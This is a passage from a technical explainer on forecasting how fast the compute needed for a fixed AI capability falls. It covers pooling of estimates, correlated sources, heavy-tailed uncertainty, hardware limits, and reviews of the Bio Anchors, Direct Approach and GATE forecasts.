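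Log-linear pooling has an advantage when the sources overlap. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that it gives more influence to experts who assign a low probability to an outcome, whereas a mixture can keep much of the probability that other experts assign. It is also "externally Bayesian", a property that Cooke traces to Genest and Zidek. If new evidence bears equally on every source, updating each source before pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Updating multiplies every density by the same function $L$, and because the weights add up to 1, the powers of $L$ multiply back to $L$. A mixture generally lacks this property, because the new evidence should also change the sources' weights.

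A stronger version gives every source a power of 1, which multiplies the distributions, so each new study narrows the result. *Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) notes that this applies when independent data estimate the same quantity. Multiplying the four distributions here gives a rate of 0.43, with a 95% range from 0.30 to 0.61. That range excludes all four original estimates, so the assumption that they are independent estimates of the same quantity is clearly wrong.

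### Letting the true rates differ

A *random-effects model*, common in medical research, assumes that each study measures its own true rate and that these true rates vary around a shared average. On the log scale, study $i$'s estimate has variance $s_i^2 + \tau^2$, where $s_i$ is the study's standard error and $\tau^2$ is the *between-study variance*. More precise studies still get more weight, but a large $\tau^2$ makes the weights nearly equal.

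A standard way to estimate $\tau^2$ starts by taking each estimate's distance from the precision-weighted average, dividing it by that estimate's standard deviation, and adding up the squares. If sampling error were the only cause of disagreement, the total for four studies would be about 3. Here it is 44, which implies a between-study standard deviation $\tau$ of about 1.3 on the log scale.

The model can then predict the true rate in a new setting, which is what a forecaster needs. The published output of such models is often an interval for the *average* true rate, which is narrower and can mislead a forecaster who uses it for a single case. With Tadepalli's sources, the predicted 95% range is far too wide to be useful:

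| Method | Median rate | 95% range | Range as annual factors | Chance of a rate below 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's formula | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 1.5× to 7.5× | 2.5% |
| Quantile averaging of rates | 0.92 | 0.40 to 2.12 | 1.5× to 8.4× | 3% |
| Mixture | 0.96 | 0.07 to 2.52 | 1.07× to 12× | 18% |
| Log-linear pool | 0.54 | 0.26 to 1.13 | 1.3× to 3.1× | 25% |
| Random effects, new setting | 0.55 | 0.03 to 10 | 1.03× to 30,000× | 43% |

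The last row ignores Tadepalli's weights and treats the estimate of $\tau^2$ as exact, though four studies can't determine it well. The model also assumes that true rates vary symmetrically on the log scale, so one very low estimate implies that very high rates are plausible too. Without the source at 0.09, the estimated between-study variance is zero, because the other three sources agree more closely than expected from their intervals. Almost all the disagreement therefore comes from that source, and the forecaster should find out where its estimate came from before choosing a formula.

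### When to choose instead of pool

The 0.09 estimate comes from the first version of the retraining experiments, which accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli divides out the 2,700-fold part that depends on scale. The remaining 2.6-fold gain, spread over eleven years, is 0.09 a year. This rate is low because it uses a narrower definition of progress, so a larger sample of models would not bring it closer to the other estimates.

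This definition suits a fixed-capability forecast poorly, because replacing an old design with a Transformer still saves compute at the size of the original training run. The same study's total of 155× at 10^18 FLOP gives a rate of 0.46 over the same years. Using 0.46 instead of 0.09 would raise Tadepalli's average from 0.92 to 0.98 and cut the mixture's chance of a rate below 0.42 from 18% to 8%.

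The other three sources also measure different things. Tadepalli's model needs the cost of running AI systems, which only the first source measures. He gives it only half the weight because it relies on a small set of open models from between April 2024 and November 2025. The other sources cover about a decade and measure compute directly, but they concern training. He acknowledges that none of the four measures exactly what his model needs. Someone forecasting the compute needed to *train* a fixed capability should favor the training sources instead, since distillation can change training and running costs by very different amounts.

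If one source measures the right quantity and the others don't, the forecaster should generally use that source and widen its interval to account for the errors it leaves out. The others can serve as checks, or can be adjusted for the known difference and then pooled. Adding a precise study of the wrong quantity makes the forecast worse, whatever the pooling formula. Cooke notes that some researchers oppose combining experts' distributions unless policy requires it. When the definitions can't be reconciled, showing two forecasts side by side is a reasonable alternative.

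Pooling is more useful when several methods estimate the same quantity, or when the forecaster doesn't know which of several explanations is right. Howerton and colleagues suggest that predictions may fall into groups that need one pooling method within each group and another across groups. A forecaster could average the percentiles of several fits to the same historical record, then mix the result with a slower case in which most past gains came from larger budgets, weighting each by the probability the forecaster gives its explanation.

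Quantile averaging also works well for interpolation. Cooke's example is a pollution forecast 15 km from the source, based on forecasts at 10 km and 20 km. A mixture could be more uncertain than the forecast at 20 km, which makes little sense for a point in between. The same reasoning applies if a forecaster has one software rate for small training runs and another for very large ones, and needs one for runs in between.

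Deciding whether to discard outliers takes similar judgement. Howerton and colleagues found that discarding the highest and lowest probabilities at each value improved the mixture for 69% of simulated outcomes when one model had an extreme assumption. But they advise considering whether an outlier reflects a technical error or genuine scientific uncertainty. Discarding 0.09 is sound because it measures the wrong quantity, but discarding an estimate only because it is the lowest could remove a genuine warning.

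### Studies that share their data

Even estimates of the right quantity can agree because they share the same error. Most estimates from records of past models rely on Epoch AI's database of training compute. If its figure for GPT-4 were twice the true value, a line from GPT-4 to a correctly measured model 2.4 years later would make the yearly factor by which compute falls 1.33 times too large. Averaging studies that drew such a line would not remove the error.

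Tadepalli's sources also share authors. Neil Thompson co-wrote three of them, and two of his co-authors on one of those wrote the fourth. This overlap doesn't necessarily mean the sources share errors, but the pre-training and image-classifier studies both fit equations to records of past models, so a flaw in that approach could affect both.

*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a pooling model that allows for this kind of dependence. A simple version needs only the variance formula for correlated quantities. If $n$ studies have equally large errors with correlation $\rho$ between each pair, their average is as precise as the average of

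$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent studies. The correlation is roughly the share of the error variance that comes from common data and methods. If half the variance is shared, four studies count as 1.6 independent ones, and no number of further studies of the same kind could count as more than two. With a log standard deviation of 0.4 for each study, four independent studies would give an average with a 95% range of ×/÷1.5. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be ×/÷1.9.

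Repeated evidence shifts the weights in a mixture, though having more sources doesn't by itself narrow the distribution. Suppose a forecaster has four studies based on Epoch AI's database and one set of retraining experiments, all equally credible. Equal weights would give the database 80% of the total. Counting the four studies as 1.6 independent ones would give them a combined weight of 1.6/2.6, or 62%. Nobody has measured the correlation between these studies' errors, so the forecaster should try several values, including 1, at which the four count as one study and together get 50%.

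### How much the answer depends on this rate

In Tadepalli's model, AI research accelerates itself only if the efficiency rate exceeds the growth rate of research staff at AI laboratories, about 0.86 a year, and AI takes over research tasks quickly enough. He drew all six inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He cautions that this share is not the probability of such an acceleration.

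To see which input matters most, he calculated how much of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input exactly:

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x_i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and $x_i$ is the input. The efficiency rate alone accounts for 45% of the variance. The growth of research staff accounts for 11%, and no other input accounts for more than 2%. Learning all five other inputs together would remove 24% of the variance. The remaining 31% depends on combinations of the efficiency rate with the other inputs, so it can't be assigned to the efficiency rate alone or to the others alone. The two conditions never hold together in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but they do in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth.

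These shares depend on the width of the pooled distribution, and a mixture would probably raise the 45%. A mixture would hardly change the chance of meeting the efficiency condition, because the threshold of 0.86 is close to the medians of both the mixture and Tadepalli's pool. The chance is 56% with Tadepalli's pool and, by a rough calculation, about 57% with a mixture. With the log-linear pool, it would be about 13%.

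The choice of pooling method matters more for a forecast of compute reduction, because the forecast uses the whole distribution. If the rate stays constant for three years, Tadepalli's pool gives a median reduction of 16×, with an 80% interval from 5.2× to 100×. The mixture gives a similar median of 18×, but its 80% interval is wider, from 1.3× to about 225×.

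## How does the uncertainty grow with time, and how heavy are the tails?

The three-year ranges for Tadepalli's sources assume a constant rate, so a forecaster who gets the rate wrong makes the same proportional error every year. The opposite assumption is that the rate varies independently from year to year, so good and bad years partly cancel. The two assumptions give the same range for the first year but very different ranges after that.

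Let $\sigma$ be the log standard deviation of the first year's reduction. With an unknown constant rate, the logarithm of the total after $T$ years is $T$ times the first year's logarithm, so its standard deviation is $T\sigma$. With independent shocks the variances add, which gives $\sqrt{T}\,\sigma$. The one-year dollar forecast had a median of 13.4× and an 80% interval of 2.7× to 67×, and it extends as follows:

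| Years | Median | 80% interval, constant rate | 80% interval, independent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4× | 2.7× to 67× | 2.7× to 67× |
| 2 | 180× | 7.1× to 4,500× | 18× to 1,800× |
| 3 | 2,400× | 19× to 305,000× | 150× to 40,000× |
| 5 | 430,000× | 140× to 1.4 billion× | 12,000× to 16 million× |

The truth is probably a mixture of the two. If $\sigma_r$ is the uncertainty about the long-run rate and $\sigma_y$ is the size of the yearly shocks, then

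$$\sigma_T^2 = T^2\sigma_r^2 + T\sigma_y^2.$$

In the earlier example of 24 independent ideas, the yearly log standard deviation was 0.45. Yearly shocks of that size would explain only 13% of the first year's variance, and the three-year interval would be 23× to 250,000×, close to the constant-rate case. If yearly shocks explained half, the interval would be 46× to 126,000×. Choosing between these requires knowing how much progress varies from year to year, and other technologies have longer records of that than AI does.

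### Lessons from 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. They treat the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a *random walk with drift*:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a normally distributed shock with standard deviation $K$. A shock has a permanent effect in this model because each year starts from where the last one ended. If we fitted a straight trend line instead, we would expect the cost to return to the line after a shock.

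The forecaster estimates the drift as $\hat\mu$, the average of the last $m$ yearly changes, and extends it $\tau$ years ahead. The error is

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_{t+i}.$$

The average of $m$ independent changes has variance $K^2/m$, so the first term has variance $K^2\tau^2/m$. The second has variance $K^2\tau$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

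$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The formula reflects both earlier assumptions, with the $\tau$ term coming from independent shocks and the $\tau^2/m$ term from not knowing the rate. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. The forecaster also has to estimate $K$ from the same $m$ changes, so the normal distribution is replaced by a *Student-t distribution* with $m-1$ degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has more probability in the tails.

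Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts. For each technology, they took six consecutive years of data ($m=5$), forecast the cost in every later year of the record, then moved the starting point forward a year and repeated this. That produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, but the mean squared error was about twice what the simple formula gives.

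Their explanation is that shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They add this *autocorrelation* by letting part of each year's shock $v_t$ carry over into the next year:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}.$$

If $v_t$ has variance $s^2$, the variance of the forecast error becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = s^2\left\{\left[(1+\theta)^2 - \frac{2\theta}{m}\right]\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right) - 2\theta\right\}.$$

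Setting $\theta = 0$ gives the simple formula. A value of 0.63 matches the hindcast errors well, and for long records and horizons it multiplies the variance by about 1.9. Estimating $\theta$ from the individual records gives only about 0.25, which predicts errors that are too small. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it fits the errors, so the match is not an independent test, although a single value had to fit twenty different horizons.

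Autocorrelation matters most for unlikely outcomes. In their forecast for solar panels, which had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, they gave a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without autocorrelation, the same inputs give about 1.3%.

Switching to a different model might not reduce the error much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production instead of time. The two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so averaging their forecasts would leave most of the error.

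Applying these results to AI requires care. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies in the original collection because their improvement over the full record was not statistically significant. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so the hindcasts have an advantage over real forecasts. Even with that advantage, progress more than eleven years ahead tended to be slower than predicted.

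AI software also improves faster than anything in the collection, where the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3× cheaper a year. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted two lines to this relationship. For software progress of 10× a year, one line gives a yearly log standard deviation of 0.92, and shocks of that size would account for about half of the first year's variance. The other gives 1.77, which is more than the whole spread of the one-year forecast. Both are long extrapolations, but they suggest that yearly shocks are larger than the 24-idea example implies. On that evidence, 46× to 126,000× is a better mechanical extension of the one-year forecast than either extreme.

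### What a short record costs

Suppose two forecasters each measure yearly shocks with a log standard deviation of 0.5, one from three yearly changes and the other from ten. Their three-year forecasts have the following ranges around the median:

| Yearly changes in the record | 80% interval | 98% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ×/÷10 | ×/÷5,100 |
| 5 | ×/÷5.4 | ×/÷61 |
| 10 | ×/÷3.9 | ×/÷16 |
| Unlimited | ×/÷3.0 | ×/÷7.5 |

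These figures use the simple formula. With $\theta = 0.63$, the 80% interval for ten changes widens from ×/÷3.9 to ×/÷5.6.

The short record makes the estimate of the drift less precise. Three years are also too few to show reliably how much progress varies, since they can be similar by luck, and this is the main reason the 98% interval is so wide. With $m=3$ the theoretical mean squared error is infinite, although the 80% interval is still usable.

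Many AI records are about this short. The trend lines through benchmark scores begin with GPT-4 in March 2023 at the earliest, and some cover only a few months. Measuring more often over the same period improves the estimate of the variability but not of the drift, because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points. With twelve quarterly changes instead of three yearly ones, the 80% interval in the first row narrows to ×/÷5.3 if the quarterly shocks are independent, which is still wider than the interval from ten years of annual data.

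### Where heavy tails come from

A distribution has *heavy tails* if extreme outcomes are much more common than in a normal distribution with a similar middle. For a reduction factor, the relevant comparison is on the log scale.

Uncertainty about the variance is enough to produce heavy tails. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks the log standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The 80% interval is ×/÷3.6 for this mixture and ×/÷4.2 for a single normal distribution with the same overall variance. But the mixture gives three times the normal's probability of exceeding 20 times the median, and about 24 times its probability of exceeding 90 times the median. Checking only the 80% intervals would not reveal this difference.

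Disagreement between sources has a similar effect, and it grows with time. If one study finds 3× a year and another 10×, their forecasts differ by a factor of 3.3 after one year and 37 after three. On a log scale, the gap between the forecasts grows in proportion to $T$, while the spread that independent shocks add to each forecast grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. A mixture of the two forecasts can therefore start with one broad peak and later split into two.

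Rare, large innovations also add uncertainty. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) looked for them in catalogues listing about 1.74 million electronic components. They tracked the near-best value available for 29 capabilities, such as memory speed, and counted an advance whenever that value improved by more than about 1.26× between observations. Of the resulting episodes, 77.8% lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first jump made up 79.3% of the total logarithmic gain on average.

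The second figure overstates how concentrated progress generally is, because every window starts with a year chosen for its large gain. Even so, a short record can miss the large gains. If a breakthrough has a one-in-five chance of occurring each year, a three-year record has a 51% chance of containing none. A forecaster who relied on such a record would underestimate both the average rate and its variability. Advances may also be hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong extended the analysis to 204 capabilities and found that adding data on competing manufacturers and the range of products for sale did not improve predictions of the next advance.

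Jumps matter less over longer horizons, because the total change includes more of them and they tend to average out. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in the yearly shocks, and in their simulations heavy-tailed shocks raised forecast errors mostly at short horizons. Uncertainty about the long-run rate does not average out, so over several years it is the larger source of extreme forecasts.

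### Forecasts with no mean

A lognormal reduction has a finite mean, but it soon stops being useful. In the three-year dollar forecast with a constant rate, the median is 2,400× and the mean is about 3 million×, higher than 97% of the distribution.

The mean becomes infinite if the *rate* is lognormal, as it is in Tadepalli's pool. Write the yearly rate as $g = g_0e^{sZ}$, where $g_0$ is the median rate, $s$ its log standard deviation and $Z$ a standard normal variable. The reduction after $T$ years is $e^{gT}$, so its mean is

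$$\mathbb{E}[e^{gT}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(Tg_0e^{sz} - \frac{z^2}{2}\right)dz.$$

As $z$ increases, $e^{sz}$ eventually grows faster than $z^2/2$, however small $s$ is. The integrand then increases without limit, so the integral is infinite. A Student-t distribution on the rate also makes the integral infinite, because its tail shrinks only like a power of the rate while the reduction grows exponentially with the rate.

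A simulation will still produce an average, but it depends on the largest draws. In Tadepalli's pool, the median three-year reduction is 16×, but about one draw in 3.5 million is five standard deviations above the median and gives a reduction of about 700 million×. In a simulation of 3.5 million draws, that one draw would add about 200 to the average.

The forecaster should therefore report percentiles, or the probability of passing a stated threshold, rather than the mean reduction. The mean share of the original compute still needed is finite with a lognormal rate, because a positive rate keeps that share between 0 and 1. With a Student-t distribution for the rate, even this mean is infinite, because the tail of negative rates implies enormous increases in compute. Real reductions are finite, and capping them in the forecast would make the mean reduction finite too, but its value would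 then depend mostly on where the forecaster set the cap.

### Limits on hardware

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, builds such ceilings into its forecasts. It estimates that a dollar spent on an H100 now buys about 10^18 FLOP per year of use. Hardware progress then slows as price-performance $H$ approaches a maximum:

$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = g_H \times \frac{\ln H^{\max} - \ln H}{\ln H^{\max} - \ln H_0}.$$

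The fraction equals 1 at the start and falls to 0 at the ceiling. If the underlying rate $g_H$ is constant and $X = \ln(H^{\max}/H_0)$, the solution is

$$\ln\frac{H}{H_0} = X\left(1 - e^{-g_HT/X}\right).$$

One guide to the maximum is the physical limit on chip efficiency. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that chips using CMOS, today's standard technology, could reach about 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, roughly 207 times the H100's efficiency. The log standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so an 80% interval for the remaining gain runs from about 26× to 1,600×. The ratio is safer to use than the absolute figure. Dividing the absolute figure by the ratio gives an H100 efficiency 16 times higher than the one calculated from the chip's dense 16-bit speed and 700-watt power limit. The paper's ceiling therefore probably assumes much smaller number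 formats.

A limit on energy efficiency doesn't directly limit FLOP per dollar, because most of the cost is the chip. At an illustrative $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses $0.07 of electricity an hour, compared with $0.74 an hour for its purchase price spread over four years. Even if chips became free and efficiency reached its ceiling, the cost of electricity would keep the cost of computation from falling more than roughly 2,000-fold.

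Neither limit would have much effect within three years. If FLOP per dollar could rise by at most 207×, the *GATE* formula would lower the median three-year hardware gain only from 2.4× to 2.3×. Over ten years it would halve the gain, from 19× to 9.6×. *GATE* also caps the world's total computation at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, which limits the largest possible projects but doesn't change how much compute a fixed capability needs.

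A nearer risk is that hardware progress stalls. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast that GPU speeds would stop rising between about 2027 and 2035, when transistors can no longer shrink. Chips could still become cheaper to make after that, so FLOP per dollar might keep improving. A stall would lower the dollar forecast by at most the expected hardware gain, which is small compared with the uncertainty about software.

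### Does the upper tail make sense?

The tail of the three-year forecast comes almost entirely from software. If the rate stays constant for all three years, software's one-year interval of 2× to 50× becomes 8× to 125,000×. *GATE* assumes that software has a ceiling too, partly because many standard algorithms already run as fast as theory allows, but nobody has derived a ceiling for training an AI model. The forecaster can instead convert the reduction into a compute requirement and ask whether anyone could plausibly train the model with that little compute.

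After a 125,000× reduction, matching a model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP would take 3 × 10^19 FLOP, about a fortieth to a sixtieth of GPT-2's estimated training compute. That is less than the 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP Karpathy used in January 2026 to match GPT-2, a far weaker model. His server could perform 3 × 10^19 FLOP in about two hours. That much compute would train a model of GPT-2's size on only about 3.4 billion tokens, a third of the text GPT-2 was trained on.

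A one-in-ten chance of this is hard to believe. The median is also demanding, since a 1,000× reduction would leave a requirement of 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP, only two to three times GPT-2's compute. The probability that the requirement falls below GPT-2's compute is 38% under the constant-rate forecast and 30% under the forecast with independent shocks.

Modern methods match GPT-2 with perhaps 27 to 44 times fewer FLOP, so GPT-2's compute is not a physical minimum, and a run with that much compute today would produce a much better model. But those savings took seven years, and they are the best evidence of how quickly the requirement falls at this scale. An annual factor measured on models thousands of times larger may not apply to models this small.

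If a forecaster nevertheless takes GPT-2's compute as the floor, the total software reduction can't exceed about 3,200×. The result then depends heavily on how the forecast applies the limit:

| Treatment of the limit | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8× | 1,000× | 125,000× |
| Set higher outcomes to 3,200× | 8× | 1,000× | 3,200× |
| Discard higher outcomes | 3× | 155× | 1,700× |
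| Slow down gradually, as in *GATE* | 6.3× | 100× | 480× |

Setting high outcomes to the limit makes sense if progress could continue at full speed until it reached the limit. Discarding them treats the limit as evidence against fast rates, so it lowers the whole distribution. Gradual slowing seems the most realistic of the three if savings become harder to find, but it also cuts the median tenfold, so the forecaster has to justify the limit as carefully as the rate.

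Forecasts for slower technologies show how much a built-in limit on growth can narrow the uncertainty. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, assume that the use of a technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. Their 90% interval for the world's solar generation in 2050, 24 years ahead, is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, so the upper end is about 16 times the lower. In the constant-rate dollar forecast, the ratio is about 16,000 after three years.

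### If AI automates AI research

All these methods assume that past rates and variability will still apply. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break. Their data include several breaks, and the hindcast errors reflect their effects. They conclude that breaks are neither large nor common enough to prevent forecasting. But none of the 53 technologies they studied could take over the research that improves it, as AI might.

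*GATE* represents this possibility with an equation like the one Whitfill and colleagues use, but with spending on software research in place of experimental compute. If AI systems make research more productive or attract much more investment, growth speeds up unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly. When growth speeds up, there is no constant rate to estimate, and forecast errors can grow faster than linearly with time.

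The evidence from 2026 on whether software progress is accelerating is mixed. Measured rates since 2023 are higher than those for the previous decade, which is consistent with acceleration. However, the newer studies also count gains from post-training and from tuning towards popular tests, so part of the increase comes from a change in what they measure. Tadepalli's model also allows for acceleration, since research could speed itself up in about half of the draws.

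Anthropic, however, reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its own pace. This is direct evidence from a company well placed to benefit early. Doubling the pace would square the annual factor, for example from 3× to 9×, so the finding leaves room for a smaller speed-up. In a November 2026 report, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities. A model can contribute to research without meeting that standard, but the result is evidence against near-complete automation.

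A forecaster can include an acceleration as a separate scenario with its own probability, instead of stretching one distribution to cover it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary forecast for software over three years has a median of 27× and an 80% interval of 9× to 81×. In the other scenario, the pace doubles after the first year. The remaining two years then deliver four years' worth of progress, so the median becomes 243×, with the same relative spread. In each simulated draw, the program first picks a scenario and then draws a reduction from it:

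| | No acceleration | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 9× | 9.5× | 11× |
| Median | 27× | 30× | 43× |
| 90th percentile | 81× | 140× | 350× |
| 99th percentile | 200× | 730× | 1,200× |

A 10% chance of acceleration barely changes the median, but it raises the 90th percentile by 70% and more than triples the 99th. Acceleration adds less if it starts later. If the pace doubles only after the second year, the extra gain is 3× instead of 9×.

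If automated research is added as a separate scenario, the ordinary forecast must not already include it. Epoch AI's upper estimate of 50× a year may partly reflect automated research, in which case adding the scenario would count it twice. The compute slowdown that OpenAI's projections imply from about 2028 should also have its own scenario.

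## How have published forecasts combined the factors?

The best-known forecasts that combine software, hardware and spending predict when AI will transform the economy. They estimate how much effective compute a developer could afford each year and compare it with a guess at how much a transformative model would require. Someone forecasting the cost of a fixed capability can use just the software and hardware parts.

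### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, about when it would become affordable to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose effect on the world would match the Industrial Revolution's. She used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the lowest anchor is the computation a human brain does by age 32 (about 10^28 FLOP after adjustments), and the highest is all the computation done by nervous systems over evolution (about 10^41). She gave each anchor a weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the resulting mixture spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

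Her three trends had no such spread:

- The compute requirement halves every two to three years, up to a maximum reduction that differs between anchors.
- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years and levels off after six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

The first two trends imply that the cost of a fixed capability falls 1.7× to 1.9× a year, or 4.6× to 6.5× over three years. The limit on hardware doesn't affect a forecast that short, because prices would take 50 years to reach it. Combining all the parts gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

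### Where the anchors forecast went wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's projected trends with later estimates, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on hardware prices and spending, but she expected software to improve by about 1.3× a year, and the later estimate is 3.0×. Effective compute for the largest training runs grew 10.7× a year instead of the 3.6× she expected. Faster software progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap on a log scale. Most of the rest comes from companies training each model for longer, which she had left out.

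Over five years, 1.3× a year compounds to 3.7×, while 3× a year compounds to 243×. The 3× rate is uncertain, and if the true rate was nearer 10×, her error was even larger.

Cotra's main source was the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured on image classifiers. She also had a colleague's summary of an older study of six fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress than these figures implied, because researchers could work directly on narrow benchmarks but not yet on a transformative model. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and that some would prefer to assume faster progress instead.

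Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task, because matching AlexNet was easy and left little room for improvement. That explains most of it, but Cotra's adjustment also contributed. Using the 16-month figure unchanged (1.7× a year) would have closed about a third of the gap between 1.3× and 3×.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values where it needed distributions. He also guessed correctly that software would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. A distribution would have helped only if it had been wide. A symmetric interval around Cotra's rate would have had to run from about 1.07× to 3× a year to put 3× at the 90th percentile. An analyst who trusted the image-classifier record would probably have chosen a narrower interval.

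In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040. In February 2026, she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her 14 January forecasts of AI's software engineering ability already felt much too conservative. Those forecasts concern capabilities, so they don't test the software rate directly, but the error is in the same direction.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 interactive model, which uses a method called the Direct Approach, addresses the same question with a probability distribution for almost every input. It takes its compute requirement from a scaling law instead of from biology. The requirement is the training compute an AI model would need to write scientific text so well that a judge would have to read thousands of tokens to tell it from an expert's.

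The main inputs are below. The ranges are 80% intervals, and those for the second, third and fourth rows follow from the distributions in the model's appendix:

| Input | Central value | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress in image classification, orders of magnitude a year | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.78 |
| Multiplier for transferring that rate to transformative models | 0.66 | 0.36 to 1.24 |
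| Maximum software gain from 2023, orders of magnitude | 5.2 | 2.2 to 12 |
| Extra hardware gain from specialised chips, orders of magnitude a year | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.25 |
| Growth in spending on the largest run, per year | None given | 146% to 246% |
| Growth in world output, per year | 1.9% | 0.4% to 4.75% |
| Tokens a human judge needs to read | About 21,000 | 2,000 to 222,000 |

The spending figures look like a mistake. Epoch AI puts past growth at 26% to 151% a year, so it may have meant that spending is multiplied by 1.46 to 2.46 each year, which is growth of 46% to 146%. Another input reflects that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge.

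Each run of the simulation draws one value for every input, independently of the others, and projects the software gain, spending and FLOP per dollar year by year. Transformative AI arrives in the first year that the product of these three exceeds the requirement. The probability for a given year is the share of runs in which transformative AI has arrived by then. With the default inputs, this probability is 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

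For a fixed capability, only the software and hardware parts matter. Multiplying the first two rows gives a median software rate of about 1.8× a year, with an 80% interval from roughly 1.3× to 4.2×. Like Cotra, Epoch AI's staff reduced the image-classifier rate, in their case by about a third. Their interval still includes the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues found for language models a few months later, but Epoch AI's more recent best guess of 10× is well outside it.

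The model keeps each run's software rate constant, so an error in the rate compounds. Over three years, the median reduction in FLOP is about 6×, with an interval from 2× to 73×. The tail above that is very heavy. The multiplier is lognormal, so the mean reduction would be infinite without a limit. The uncertain maximum doesn't solve this, because its number of orders of magnitude is also lognormal.

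In the hardware part of the model, how long chips stay in use depends on how fast new chips improve. When chips improve by 30% a year, each one stays in use for three years. If they stopped improving, each would stay in use for 12 years, so each dollar spent on chips would buy four times as many FLOP over the chip's life. A stall in chip speeds would therefore cause a one-off gain in price-performance that partly makes up for the lost progress.

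Users could originally change any of these ranges on the web page and see the forecast update. Epoch AI turned that feature off in March 2024, so users now have to edit the published code. The appendix also has an error in the formula meant to cap gains from specialised chips at 250×. It takes the larger of the projected gain and the limit when it should take the smaller, so a model rebuilt from the appendix would apply the full 250× from the first year.

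### A rate that depends on research

Cotra and the Direct Approach both extend a software rate into the future without asking what produces it. *GATE*, the 2025 model whose ceilings appeared in the previous section, replaces the fixed rate with one that depends on research spending. Let $S$ be the software reduction factor since the start, $I$ the yearly spending on software research and $g_0$ the initial growth rate. Leaving out the ceiling, the model's equation is

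$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = g_0\, S^{-\phi}\left(\frac{I}{I_0}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra spending helps, and $\phi$ measures how much harder each further gain becomes. Multiplying both sides by $\phi S^{\phi}$ makes the left side the rate of change of $S^{\phi}$, so

$$S(t)^{\phi} = 1 + \phi g_0 \int_0^t \left(\frac{I(s)}{I_0}\right)^{\lambda} ds.$$

The default values are $g_0 = 0.70$ (a factor of 2.0 a year), $\lambda = 0.14$ and $\phi = 0.32$. They rest partly on the history of the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records of research effort. Three paths for spending then give these software reductions:

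| Research spending | After three years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 5.0× | 39× |
| Doubles every year | 6.1× | 130× |
| Grows fivefold every year | 8.2× | 1,100× |

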